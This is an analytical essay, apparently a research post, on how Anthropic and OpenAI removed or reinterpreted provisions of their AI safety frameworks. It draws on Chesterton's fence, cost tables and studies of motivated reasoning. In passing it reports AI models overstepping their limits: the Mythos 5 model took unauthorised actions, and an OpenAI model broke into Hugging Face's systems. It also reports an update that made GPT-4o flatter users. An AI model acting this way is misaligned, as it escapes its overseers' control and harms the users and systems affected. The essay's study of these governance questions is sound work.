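Anthropic had already paused training earlier in the year. In August, Axios reported Anthropic's view that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, but around the start of September the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links this pause to two incidents reported in late July, in one of which the Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning.

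These pauses show that a company doesn't need a pause commitment to pause. In version 3.1 of its policy, published in April, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it.

They are much weaker evidence that the commitment was unnecessary. Karnofsky had estimated that Anthropic would probably have to pause for years, or slow down to a similar degree, to meet the highest standards in the old policy. The November training delay was six weeks, at least initially, and Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Nobody has seen what Anthropic would do if a pause were long, expensive and unpopular with investors, which is when a promise would matter most.

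Rivals were slowing down too. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach, which Altman said he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic therefore didn't face the situation the escape clause was written for, in which it would have to act alone.

Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 classifiers at least as robust as its first system, so the release pause may also partly reflect an old commitment that survived the rewrite, though Amodei didn't specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers were failing to block. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making researchers prioritize these classifiers. The November decision is therefore a poor test of how a company with no history of commitments would behave.

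A pause that depends on the company's present judgment is also harder for outsiders to check. Under version 2.2, a pause would end when Anthropic met a published standard, although people disagreed about what that standard required. The November training delay ends when Amodei and his colleagues are satisfied. His essay also leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

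Events in 2026 also weaken one of the reasons for dropping the commitment. In February, Anthropic said that the political climate had turned against regulation. By November, CyberScoop described a midterm election shaped in part by a broad voter backlash against AI. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei was asking lawmakers to consider "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching safety improvements.

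This is close to the original pause commitment, with the government enforcing it. It also fits Karnofsky's and Hubinger's accounts, in which companies' promises were supposed to turn into regulation. If changed facts justified removing the promise in February, further changes are a reason to reconsider that decision. Anthropic may be doing so. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a new policy framework on the pace of AI development.

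### What the law now requires

Until recently, a developer that broke its safety framework risked mainly its reputation. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, changed that on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

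A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Ortutay.

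New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also requires developers to comply with a published framework and justify material changes. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed a ban on deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the part of the bill the legislature originally passed that was most like a pause commitment.

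Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to proceed with developing or releasing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also keep a changelog that describes how and why they updated their safety and security framework, and give the EU's AI Office access to the updated text. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2026.

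When Karnofsky wrote that no government had come close to requiring pauses, a commenter pointed to this part of the Code and asked how it differed from the kind of law that would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment. One difference is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company that relaxes them may be able to continue without breaking its promise, as long as it can defend the new criteria to the AI Office.

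The American laws bind a company to the framework it currently publishes, not to the one its drafters wrote. Under SB 53, Anthropic could have dropped the pause commitment by publishing the new version and its reasons, which is roughly what it did in February. The safety policy may not even be the document these laws apply to. GovAI notes that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and OpenAI has a similar document.

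In effect, these laws give a policy's public meaning some legal force and require developers to explain their present judgments, but they give the drafters' private intent no formal role. A developer has to explain why it changed a provision, but neither SB 53 nor the Code explicitly requires it to record what the provision was originally meant to prevent. A company could therefore publish an honest justification for removing a safeguard and comply with the law without knowing why the safeguard was there.

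## Removing a provision when nobody knows why it is there

The English writer G. K. Chesterton argued against removing a rule without knowing its purpose in *The Thing*, a 1929 book of essays. He imagined a reformer who can't see the use of a fence or gate across a road and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. Once he can explain its use, the second reformer says, "I may allow you to destroy it".

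Chesterton reasoned that somebody built the fence on purpose, thinking it would do some good, and that a reformer can't judge whether the reason was a good one until he knows what it was. If something that people built on purpose looks completely pointless, he has probably overlooked something. Once he knows the fence's purpose, he may find grounds for removing it, because the purpose was bad, has become bad, or is no longer served. Chesterton wrote that Joan of Arc had the best justification for not wearing a skirt because she knew why women wore them.

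Many people know a shorter version of Chesterton's fence. According to The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*, John F. Kennedy wrote it in a notebook in 1945 and credited Chesterton. Kennedy's version requires people to know why the fence was put up, while Chesterton's requires a reformer to see its use, which may be different. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky credits Anthropic's rule on jailbreaks with getting many departments to cooperate, including production engineers, customer support and the teams that work with partners. Someone who knew only that the rule was meant to keep amateurs from making weapons would miss this use.

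Chesterton was defending the family home, which many generations had tried. A provision from 2023 has no such record, so the case for leaving it alone depends almost entirely on what its drafters knew.

### Asking always, or asking in proportion

Zarncke and Bloom's Alignment Forum wiki entry, *Chesterton's fence*, states a strong form of the principle, that people should not make reforms until they understand the reasoning behind the existing state of affairs. It makes no exception for trivial provisions or for those whose reasons nobody can recover.

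The weak form is that people should look for the reason behind a provision in proportion to the harm a mistake would do, then decide based on what they find. An example shows how this differs from the strong form. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that removing a provision saves a company 2, that the loss would be 100 if the threat behind the provision is real, and that finding out costs 1.

| Chance that the threat is real | Remove without asking | Keep the rule | Inquire first |
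|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 0 | 0.99 |

If there is a 5% chance that the threat is real, removing the rule blindly saves 2 but loses 5 on average, for a net loss of 3. An inquiry costs 1, and 95% of the time the company learns that the threat isn't real and saves 2 by removing the rule. Its average gain is 0.9 (0.95 × 2 − 1). If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected loss from blind removal is 0.5, which is less than the cost of an inquiry, so inquiring isn't worthwhile.

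The strong form is therefore wrong in the second row. With these numbers, the company should remove the rule without investigating if the chance of a real threat is below about 1%, investigate if the chance is between 1% and 50%, and keep the rule without investigating if it is higher. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the company should start investigating at about 0.1%. For catastrophic risks, the weak form comes quite close to the strong one.

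The example makes asking look easier than it is. It assumes that an inquiry always ends in an answer, which is least likely at a company that has forgotten its reasons. Suppose instead that a search finds the reason 90% of the time if the threat is real, and finds nothing if it isn't. A company that starts at 5% and finds nothing should lower its estimate to about 0.5%:

0.05 × 0.1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.005

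Removing the rule is then worth about 1.5. Searching is worth about 0.4 on average, after subtracting its cost and allowing for the cases in which the company finds the reason. But if the company has lost so many records and people that it would find a real reason only 20% of the time, an empty search lowers the estimated chance that one exists only to about 4%. Removal would still lose 2 on average, so the search would not change the decision. With these numbers, searching is worthwhile only if the company would find a real reason at least 82% of the time.

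"We looked and found nothing" is a good argument for removal only if the company keeps good records. A company without good records does better to keep rules it doesn't understand, and it will accumulate them. If somebody has written the reason in a changelog, the effort of asking might be 0.1 instead of 1, and inquiry at the 5% level is worth 1.8 instead of 0.9.

The example also assumes that the same people receive the savings and bear the losses. If an AI company drops a safeguard, it saves the money and the public bears most of the risk. A company that counted only a tenth of the loss would value blind removal at 1.5 even at the 5% level, and wouldn't inquire.

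A programmer who doesn't know what an old file is for can delete it, run the tests and restore it if something breaks. This works only because earlier programmers, in effect, recorded in the tests what the software had to do. An AI developer has no such test to show beforehand that deleting a safety provision would cause harm. It could restore a deleted reporting duty within a week, but it couldn't undo the release of a pathogen in the meantime.

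### What the companies removed and why

OpenAI and Anthropic have both removed or demoted provisions, and their published reasons range from a full paragraph to nothing:

| Provision | Removed or demoted | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of ASL-2 models against distillation | Anthropic, October 2024 | These models hadn't reached harmful thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons as a tracked category | OpenAI, April 2025 | Classified expertise, physical barriers, and research that needs a classified setting |
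| Persuasion as a tracked category | OpenAI, April 2025 | Doesn't fit the criteria for severe harm |
| Low and Medium risk levels | OpenAI, April 2025 | Had no operational role |
| Promise to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Anthropic, March 2025 | Thresholds don't come grouped in levels |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic, February 2026 | None in the policy |
| References to cyber operations | Anthropic, February 2026 | None in the policy |

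The changelog entry on distillation in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a good example for the other entries to follow. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which lets a rival copy abilities without stealing the weights. Anthropic explained that it no longer promised to prevent distillation of its weaker models because they weren't yet dangerous, but that it remained a concern for more capable ones. A successor who reads the entry learns what the provision guarded against and when to reconsider it.

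OpenAI's explanation for demoting nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories is nearly as useful. OpenAI wrote that basic information about weapon design is public, but that building a working weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialized equipment. It said it would keep testing whether its models refuse requests for help. If AI models began to supply the classified expertise, a later reader would know that this barrier had weakened and that the physical ones remained.

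But part of OpenAI's argument is that the risk is hard to study. A company can't fully investigate nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so the category does badly on the framework's requirement that a risk be measurable. This difficulty is a reason to seek help from governments, as OpenAI said it would, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

### Persuasion and the lower risk levels

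In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. A model would reach the Critical level if it could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. Two years later OpenAI removed the category and did not keep it even as a subject for research.

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It also said it would go on restricting political uses of its products and investigating misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote several critics of the change, but also describe an outside safety researcher who found it reasonable. The researcher thought persuasion was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than helping someone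 with a chemical weapon.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz replied that these reasons apply to mild persuasion but not to the Critical level, because no society could organize a response to a model that can convince almost anyone of anything. He thought the only technical ground for exclusion was OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He argued that victims of a sufficiently persuasive model might not want a remedy, because the model would have persuaded them that nothing was wrong.

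OpenAI adopted that requirement, one of five criteria for tracked categories, in the same revision that removed persuasion. This wasn't improper, since new criteria can be better than old ones, but the company explained only why persuasion fails the 2025 criteria, not what the 2023 drafters had feared at the Critical level or why that no longer worried it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and others who had worked on preparedness were still at OpenAI and could have told their colleagues, so the company may have known the old reason, but a successor with only the two documents would not know it.

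Later that month OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in a way that made it agree with almost anything users told it, and then withdrew the update. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* mentions a Rolling Stone report that this behaviour could interact dangerously with mental illness. The critics could cite the fact that OpenAI had released a model with a harmful influence on some users, but OpenAI also noticed and reversed the mistake, which suggests that this kind of harm can be remedied. The episode is weak evidence about the Critical level, because flattery is a long way from the ability to convince almost anyone.

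OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. Mowshowitz accepted that every decent model was at least Medium by then, and that everybody agreed on releasing Medium models, but he had found the levels useful for thinking. He had rated a late 2023 version of GPT-4 between about 1.5 and 2.2 in every category, on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). The scale let outsiders see how far a model was from danger.

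The levels also had a function inside the company. As Goldman and Kahn point out, OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a Medium risk, so safeguards had to reduce the risk to Medium or lower. The Medium level lost this function only in version 2, when OpenAI instead required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's reason is correct for 2025 but would mislead someone who wanted to know why the level had existed.

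Deleting the levels also deleted the explanations beside them. At the Low level, for example, the beta explained that finding a software flaw isn't dangerous by itself. That explanation also helps readers understand the High and Critical levels, and version 2's table of thresholds has nothing like it.

In 2025 OpenAI also dropped the beta framework's "unknown unknowns" category, which covered dangers that nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI would now revise the framework only once such a danger became known, whereas the category was meant to prepare for it before then. The new criteria require OpenAI to be able to describe how a risk would lead to severe harm, so an unidentified danger can't qualify. The drafters had included the category because they didn't know every danger, so a successor who asked which specific threat it addressed wouldn't find one.

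Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on version 2's changelog, which he found incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI now ordinarily exempts them if the original model was below the High level and there's no reason to expect a large jump in ability. Outsiders and former staff can evidently still preserve a company's institutional memory, but only when they compare the documents themselves.

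### The promise to define ASL-4

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level of its safety system, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete, this meant that before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to write both the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and a set of "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to those thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy had high-level thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed warning tests.

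Anthropic had dropped the promise that March. It explained in its changelog that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels, so defining each level before reaching the one below would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its public update page, Anthropic mentioned the new promise but not the old one.

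When Obsolete asked about the missing definition, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision and to past versions on the company's website. Obsolete later corrected its article to say that a marked-up PDF did discuss the change. The remarks it quotes from the spokesperson don't include the reason given in the changelog, which was less than two months old. Perhaps the spokesperson was just busy on the day of a big release, but writing a reason down doesn't help much if the person answering questions doesn't use it.

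Anthropic's reason for replacing the promise concerns its form more than its purpose. The promise presumably existed so that, before building a model that might be close to the next danger, the company would know what that danger looked like and what it would have to do about it. That doesn't require grouping thresholds into levels. The new promise serves part of this purpose, because Anthropic must reconsider its thresholds at each upgrade, but it can do so without writing any tests.

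Later events suggest that the old promise had some value. Karnofsky writes that the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract", and that the choice seemed to be between trying long shots that would probably waste resources and improving security gradually in the hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers in the time available without a pause or its equivalent. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the ASL-4 standards and the implied pause from its policy. GovAI notes that the company had never clearly defined those standards.

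If Anthropic had been required to write a full ASL-4 standard before training Opus 4, it might have had to admit publicly in 2025 that it couldn't meet one. The admission would have been embarrassing but informative, and would have given rivals and lawmakers an extra year to respond. The requirement might also have produced a long list of controls that turned out to be wrong, which is Anthropic's current objection to such lists. People inside the company already knew about the difficulty, since Karnofsky had been pushing for a different approach for about a year before the rewrite.

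### The removals without a reason

Until February 2026, Anthropic's weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. GovAI found no explanation in the new policy and suggested that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Version 3.0 is the largest rewrite so far, but its changelog entry is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement.

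A reader can piece together a plausible reason from version 3.4. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns events on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A radiological bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, would fall far short of that. A nuclear weapon could cause enormous damage, but an AI model can't supply the uranium needed to build one. This could easily be right, but it is a guess from the surviving text, and an employee in 2030 would have to guess in the same way.

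Anthropic's policy may still partly cover nuclear weapons. Its threshold for automated research includes AI that could dramatically accelerate top research teams in fields that affect international security, and it lists weapons development as an example. But for now, the company tests only for the automation of AI research.

Anthropic has published four more versions since, and as of July 2026 it had not restored the radiological and nuclear thresholds. No publicly known event has tested that decision, but nine months without one is little evidence about a risk this rare. OpenAI made almost the same choice ten months earlier and wrote down why, so its staff can check whether the reasons still hold.

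The cyber references are different because Anthropic had never set a threshold for hacking. GovAI notes that the old policy only listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment". Removing the references therefore took away a public sign that Anthropic was looking into the risk, but no safeguard depended on them.

Events in the following months nonetheless weakened the case that hacking was too minor to include. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, and on 1 September OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical for hacking. If Anthropic dropped the references because it thought hacking couldn't be catastrophic, its main rival reached the opposite conclusion about its own model within about six months. Anthropic may have had another reason, such as wanting to handle hacking under its usage rules, but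 nobody can tell from the policy.

Some of the incidents fall under a provision that Anthropic added in the same rewrite, about misaligned AI systems that could sabotage important work. That provision covers a model acting against its developer's wishes, but not a criminal who asks Claude to attack a hospital.

The removal probably also narrowed another provision. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if the safeguard reduces "our prioritized risks" much better than its own and costs no more. If hacking isn't a prioritized risk, the promise doesn't apply to OpenAI's new protections against it, however good they are. Anthropic might well copy them anyway. But anybody who deletes a category from a safety framework also narrows every other provision that refers to the list of categories, and has to read the whole document to find those provisions.

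### Objections to asking first

One objection is that Chesterton's principle makes a bias towards whatever already exists look respectable. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect this bias, using the example of a safe technology that raises human intelligence. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease in some quantity must think the present level is about the best possible. Very few of a quantity's possible values are the best, so Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the person who thinks we already have the right one. *Reversal Test*, another entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, illustrates the test with the question of whether people who oppose longer lives would want shorter ones.

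The test works well on the numbers in a safety framework. Someone who objected when Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six should say whether one month would have been better than three and, if not, give a reason for choosing three.

Such a reason may exist, and Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge. The drafters may have chosen three months to fit the sixfold safety buffer. A rough calculation from Anthropic's estimates of progress is consistent with this, but Anthropic never gave it as the reason and said that it couldn't predict such buffers with confidence. The drafters of a safety framework also chose their numbers, whereas nobody chose how intelligent humans are. Their choice is some evidence that the number is sensible, though weak evidence if they chose in a hurry.

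The test is less useful for deciding whether to have a provision at all, because there is no scale to move along. A developer could ask a similar question instead, which is whether it would adopt the provision today if it didn't already exist. OpenAI's five criteria serve roughly this purpose for risk categories. But people who have forgotten the threat will answer no just as readily as people who have studied it and found it baseless, so the question can't replace an inquiry.

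Bostrom and Ord's argument counts against the strong form of Chesterton's principle, under which a provision would stay forever if nobody could recover the reason for it. It has little force against the weak form, because asking why a rule exists doesn't commit anyone to keeping it.

A second objection is that some rules never had a good reason. Chesterton assumed that whoever put up the fence probably had one, but safety frameworks contain provisions that their drafters regarded as temporary. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a checkpoint that leads only to more tests and faster preparation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that the abilities it had described didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards.

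Reformers should allow for placeholders when they estimate the chance that a provision guards against something real. In the example above, if half of all provisions were placeholders, the 5% chance might fall to 2.5%. Blind removal would then be worth −0.5 and inquiry 0.95, so asking first would still be better. Placeholders also usually have a purpose, which is to hold a place for a better rule. Anthropic knew this and replaced the threshold with the checkpoint. If it had forgotten, it might have noticed only that the threshold was badly justified and removed it without a replacement. Drafters could save their successors a good deal of trouble by labelling placeholders when they write them.

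Karnofsky argues that old rules can damage safety as well as business. He thinks companies should aim for the most risk reduction they can get for a given commercial burden. A rule that demands a lot of work for a modest benefit takes up the time of the people who care most about safety, makes staff follow its letter instead of its spirit, and turns colleagues against safety policies in general. He worries that Anthropic's emphasis on protecting model weights led it to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements to its general security. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy.

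This is a strong argument against keeping a rule just because it is there. In the cost example, it means that removal might save 20 instead of 2. At a 5% chance of a real threat, keeping the rule is still worth 0, but removing it without asking is now worth 15, and asking first is worth 18. Keeping an unexplained rule is now a serious mistake, but asking first is still the best choice. The chance of a real threat at which asking becomes worthwhile rises only slightly, from about 1% to 1.25%.

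Karnofsky's conduct fits this result. He had helped to develop the idea of such policies, spent more than a year advising Anthropic on implementing its version, and could list what the old rules had achieved before he argued for replacing them. He probably met Chesterton's test of knowing why a rule exists before removing it. He is uncertain whether the jailbreak protections were worth the effort, and Anthropic kept them. The same rewrite removed the radiological, nuclear and cyber provisions, and the public has no comparable account of what anyone at Anthropic thought they were for.

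## Telling forgetting from motivated reinterpretation

Outsiders can't tell why Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy. Its staff may have forgotten what the provision was for, or they may have remembered and found it convenient to conclude that it no longer mattered. A company that forgets needs better records, but one that interprets its rules to suit itself will interpret its records the same way, so it needs someone outside who can object.

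Forgetting is hard to tell from motivated reinterpretation because people who reinterpret a rule for their own benefit often don't know that they are doing it. Motives influence what people look up and what they remember, so an employee with a motive to reinterpret a rule may sincerely not know what it was for, just like one who has forgotten.

### How motives produce honest mistakes

Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and they accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Because they did look for evidence, they feel objective and don't notice that they would have searched differently if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

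In one of Kunda's earlier experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine raised women's risk of a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who weren't at risk, coffee drinking made no difference. An employee deciding whether a new model would "significantly help" an amateur, with a release date approaching, is in much the same position as the women who drank a lot of coffee.

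People also avoid finding things out. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had one player, the dictator, choose how to pay himself and a stranger. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the stranger $1, and option B paid each $5. When dictators could see all the amounts, 74% chose B.

Other dictators saw only their own payments. A coin toss had decided whether the stranger's payments were the same as before or swapped between the two options, in which case A was better for both players. Dictators could find out by clicking a button for free, but 44% didn't. Among the dictators whose choice was the same as in the first version, 63% took the $6, compared with 26% in the first version, where dictators could see both players' payments.

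The groups were small, with 19 dictators in the first version and 32 in the second. But *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 22 studies of this kind and found similar results. About 40% of participants avoided free information about how their choices affected others, and altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when everyone had the information.

In a safety team, an old changelog entry or a former colleague's phone number is the equivalent of the button. Someone who doesn't check the entry or call the colleague can later say truthfully that they didn't know what the rule protected.

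Dana and colleagues also tried a version with two dictators, in which the stranger got $1 only if both chose the selfish option. Roughly two-thirds chose that option, perhaps because each could think of the outcome as the other's doing. Committees, boards and advisory groups approve most changes to safety frameworks, so their members could use the same excuse.

Memory can be selective too. *Motivated Misremembering of Selfish Decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 3,190 people in total. Participants divided money between themselves and strangers, and were later asked to recall how much they had given. They tended to remember being more generous than they had been, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. The effect came mainly from people who had given less than they themselves considered fair, and it disappeared when participants didn't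 feel responsible for the unfair split.

That last result matters because random memory errors could explain the others. Someone who gave nothing can only misremember upwards, so such errors would make selfish people look as if they were flattering themselves. But random errors would also appear when people weren't responsible, and the effect vanished in that case.

In *Motivated Memory in Dictator Games* (Saucet and Villeval, 2019), dictators chose between pairs of payments and then tried to recall what the other player had received. They remembered their altruistic choices better than their selfish ones, and the gap disappeared when a computer had made the choices at random. Paying for accuracy improved recall only of the altruistic choices. But when dictators got an amount wrong, there was no clear evidence that their errors made them look better.

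Both studies found that people remember their selfish choices worse when they are responsible for them, but the findings differ on whether people replace the lost memory with a more flattering one. Staff who simply forgot the intent behind a provision in a safety framework would be unable to say what it was for, while staff who remembered a more flattering version would confidently describe a looser purpose, which is harder for colleagues to catch.

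*Unethical Amnesia Responds More to Instrumental Than to Hedonic Motives* (Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,322 people played a game where they could cheat. Wanting to feel good about themselves wasn't enough to make people forget that they had cheated, but they were more likely to forget when it helped them justify their next decision, such as keeping money they hadn't earned. If that carries over to companies, staff are most likely to forget the reason for a provision when they are about to break it.

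All of these were games with strangers over small sums, and participants were recalling their own choices, not the purpose of a rule that someone else wrote. A successor who had no part in drafting a provision has less to feel guilty about than the drafter, so Carlson's result may even suggest that drafters are more likely to misremember than their successors.

Even when every employee remembers a provision honestly, a company can settle on a self-serving account of it through the way it chooses among their memories. Suppose that five colleagues try to recall what a provision covered, and each has an independent 20% chance of remembering it as looser than it was. The chance that at least one does is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the meeting adopts whichever recollection causes the least trouble, the company will loosen the rule about two-thirds of the time.

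### What outsiders can check

Nobody can inspect a policy team's motives, but some evidence of them is public or could be made public. The table lists the evidence to expect under each explanation.

| | Forgetting | Motivated reinterpretation | Reasoned revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | Both ways, or mostly looser if costs are easier to see than protection | Mostly looser | Either way |
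| Timing | Any time | Just before the rule would bite | Often near that moment, but after long preparation |
| Drafters and old records | Nobody realises there is anything to ask | People avoid them, or pick the helpful ones | People consult them |
| Old purpose | Missing or wrong | Missing, or narrower than before | Stated and answered |
| Costly substitute | None | None, or a cheap one | Likely, unless the danger turned out to be small |

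**Direction.** Suppose a developer has made seven changes to its safety framework and six of them weakened it. If each change independently has the same chance p of weakening the framework, the chance of exactly six in seven is 7 × p⁶ × (1 − p).

| Explanation | Chance that a change weakens the policy | Chance of six in seven |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral forgetting | 50% | 5.5% |
| Forgetting by people who notice costs more than protection | 75% | 31% |
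| Motive | 90% | 37% |

Motive looks almost seven times better than neutral forgetting as an explanation, but forgetting is rarely neutral. Staff deal with the angry customers and slower releases a safeguard causes every week, while a threat that never materialises leaves no trace. People who have forgotten why a rule exists will therefore mostly notice reasons to loosen it. A very strict rule can also hardly be misremembered except as looser, just as the person who gave nothing could only misremember giving more.

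Six in seven is barely evidence for motive over costs-first forgetting. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand would now put motive at 54%. At these rates, it would take around 32 changes to make motive ten times as likely, and no developer's framework has been around long enough to have had that many independent changes.

The data are also hard to collect. Counting only removals would turn up only changes that weaken the policy, so the count has to include additions. Whoever codes the changes must also decide whether a rewrite like Anthropic's version 3.0 is one change or twenty. No published study seems to have coded every change at every developer in this way.

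The closest thing to a test for telling forgetting from motivated reinterpretation is a method for scoring frameworks at one point in time. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, with results from 8% to 35%. Scoring every version of each framework this way would show whether scores were rising or falling, but not why. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates these policies, did something like this for a single revision in October 2024, when it lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5.

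A rule change looks suspicious when it comes just before the rule would have forced a company to do something expensive, as when Anthropic narrowed its insider footnote days before activating ASL-3. The timing is weaker evidence if the company revises its rules often. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the 889 days up to and including version 3.0, so an unrelated event had about a 6% chance of falling in the two weeks before one of those revisions (4 × 14 ÷ 889). It then made four more revisions in 134 days, which raises the chance to 42% for an event in that period.

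Honest revisers also tend to act late, because people rarely study a rule until they have to apply it. It helps to find out when drafting began. If a team was working on a new rule before it saw the awkward test result, the result can't have prompted the rule, although expecting one may have.

A team's failure to consult a provision's drafters or records is almost no evidence of motivated reinterpretation unless the team knew it could consult them. Suppose that a team that had honestly forgotten the intent would open the records 80% of the time once told about them, and that a motivated team would do so 56% of the time, the share of Dana's dictators who clicked the button. The motivated team would then be 2.2 times as likely not to look (44% against 20%). Not looking would therefore shift a close judgment, but it wouldn't settle much.

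A company that accurately describes a provision's purpose hasn't forgotten it, but it can still give bad reasons for abandoning it. Those reasons matter as much as the description, and they should address the danger the provision was meant to guard against, not just the form of the rule. The best comparison is with something the company wrote before it had a reason to change its mind.

**A costly substitute.** A team that only wants to escape a rule has little reason to replace it with another that takes money and staff time, so this sign is probably the hardest of the five to fake. Its absence can mislead when the danger really was small, because an honest reviser would then drop the rule without replacing it, as Anthropic did when it stopped protecting its weaker models against distillation.

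The five tests are not independent, so multiplying their results together would be a mistake. The same pressure often leads a team to change a rule late, skip the records and offer no substitute.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's rule about AI that does AI research is the best case for trying out these tests, because the company has rewritten it four times and its reasons are partly public.

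Anthropic introduced the rule in October 2024. It worried that models able to advance AI development significantly could bring rapid and unpredictable progress, faster than it could evaluate the new risks. In March 2025 it split the rule into two thresholds:

- **AI R&D-4** covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. Past this point, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", identifying the most immediate risks from models that pursue goals of their own and explaining how it had dealt with them.
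- **AI R&D-5** covered a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The old policy gave little detail about the safeguards, but people generally took them to include the protection against state-backed thieves that Karnofsky thought would require a pause.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the first threshold, AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. Part of its evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

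Anthropic had made a similar admission about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. It had promised then not to rely on such judgments alone, and to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy had no AI R&D-4. GovAI pointed out that the single remaining threshold, compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, matched Anthropic's earlier definition of AI R&D-5. The affirmative case became part of the industry-wide recommendations.

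The definition then changed twice more:

| Version | What counts as crossing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
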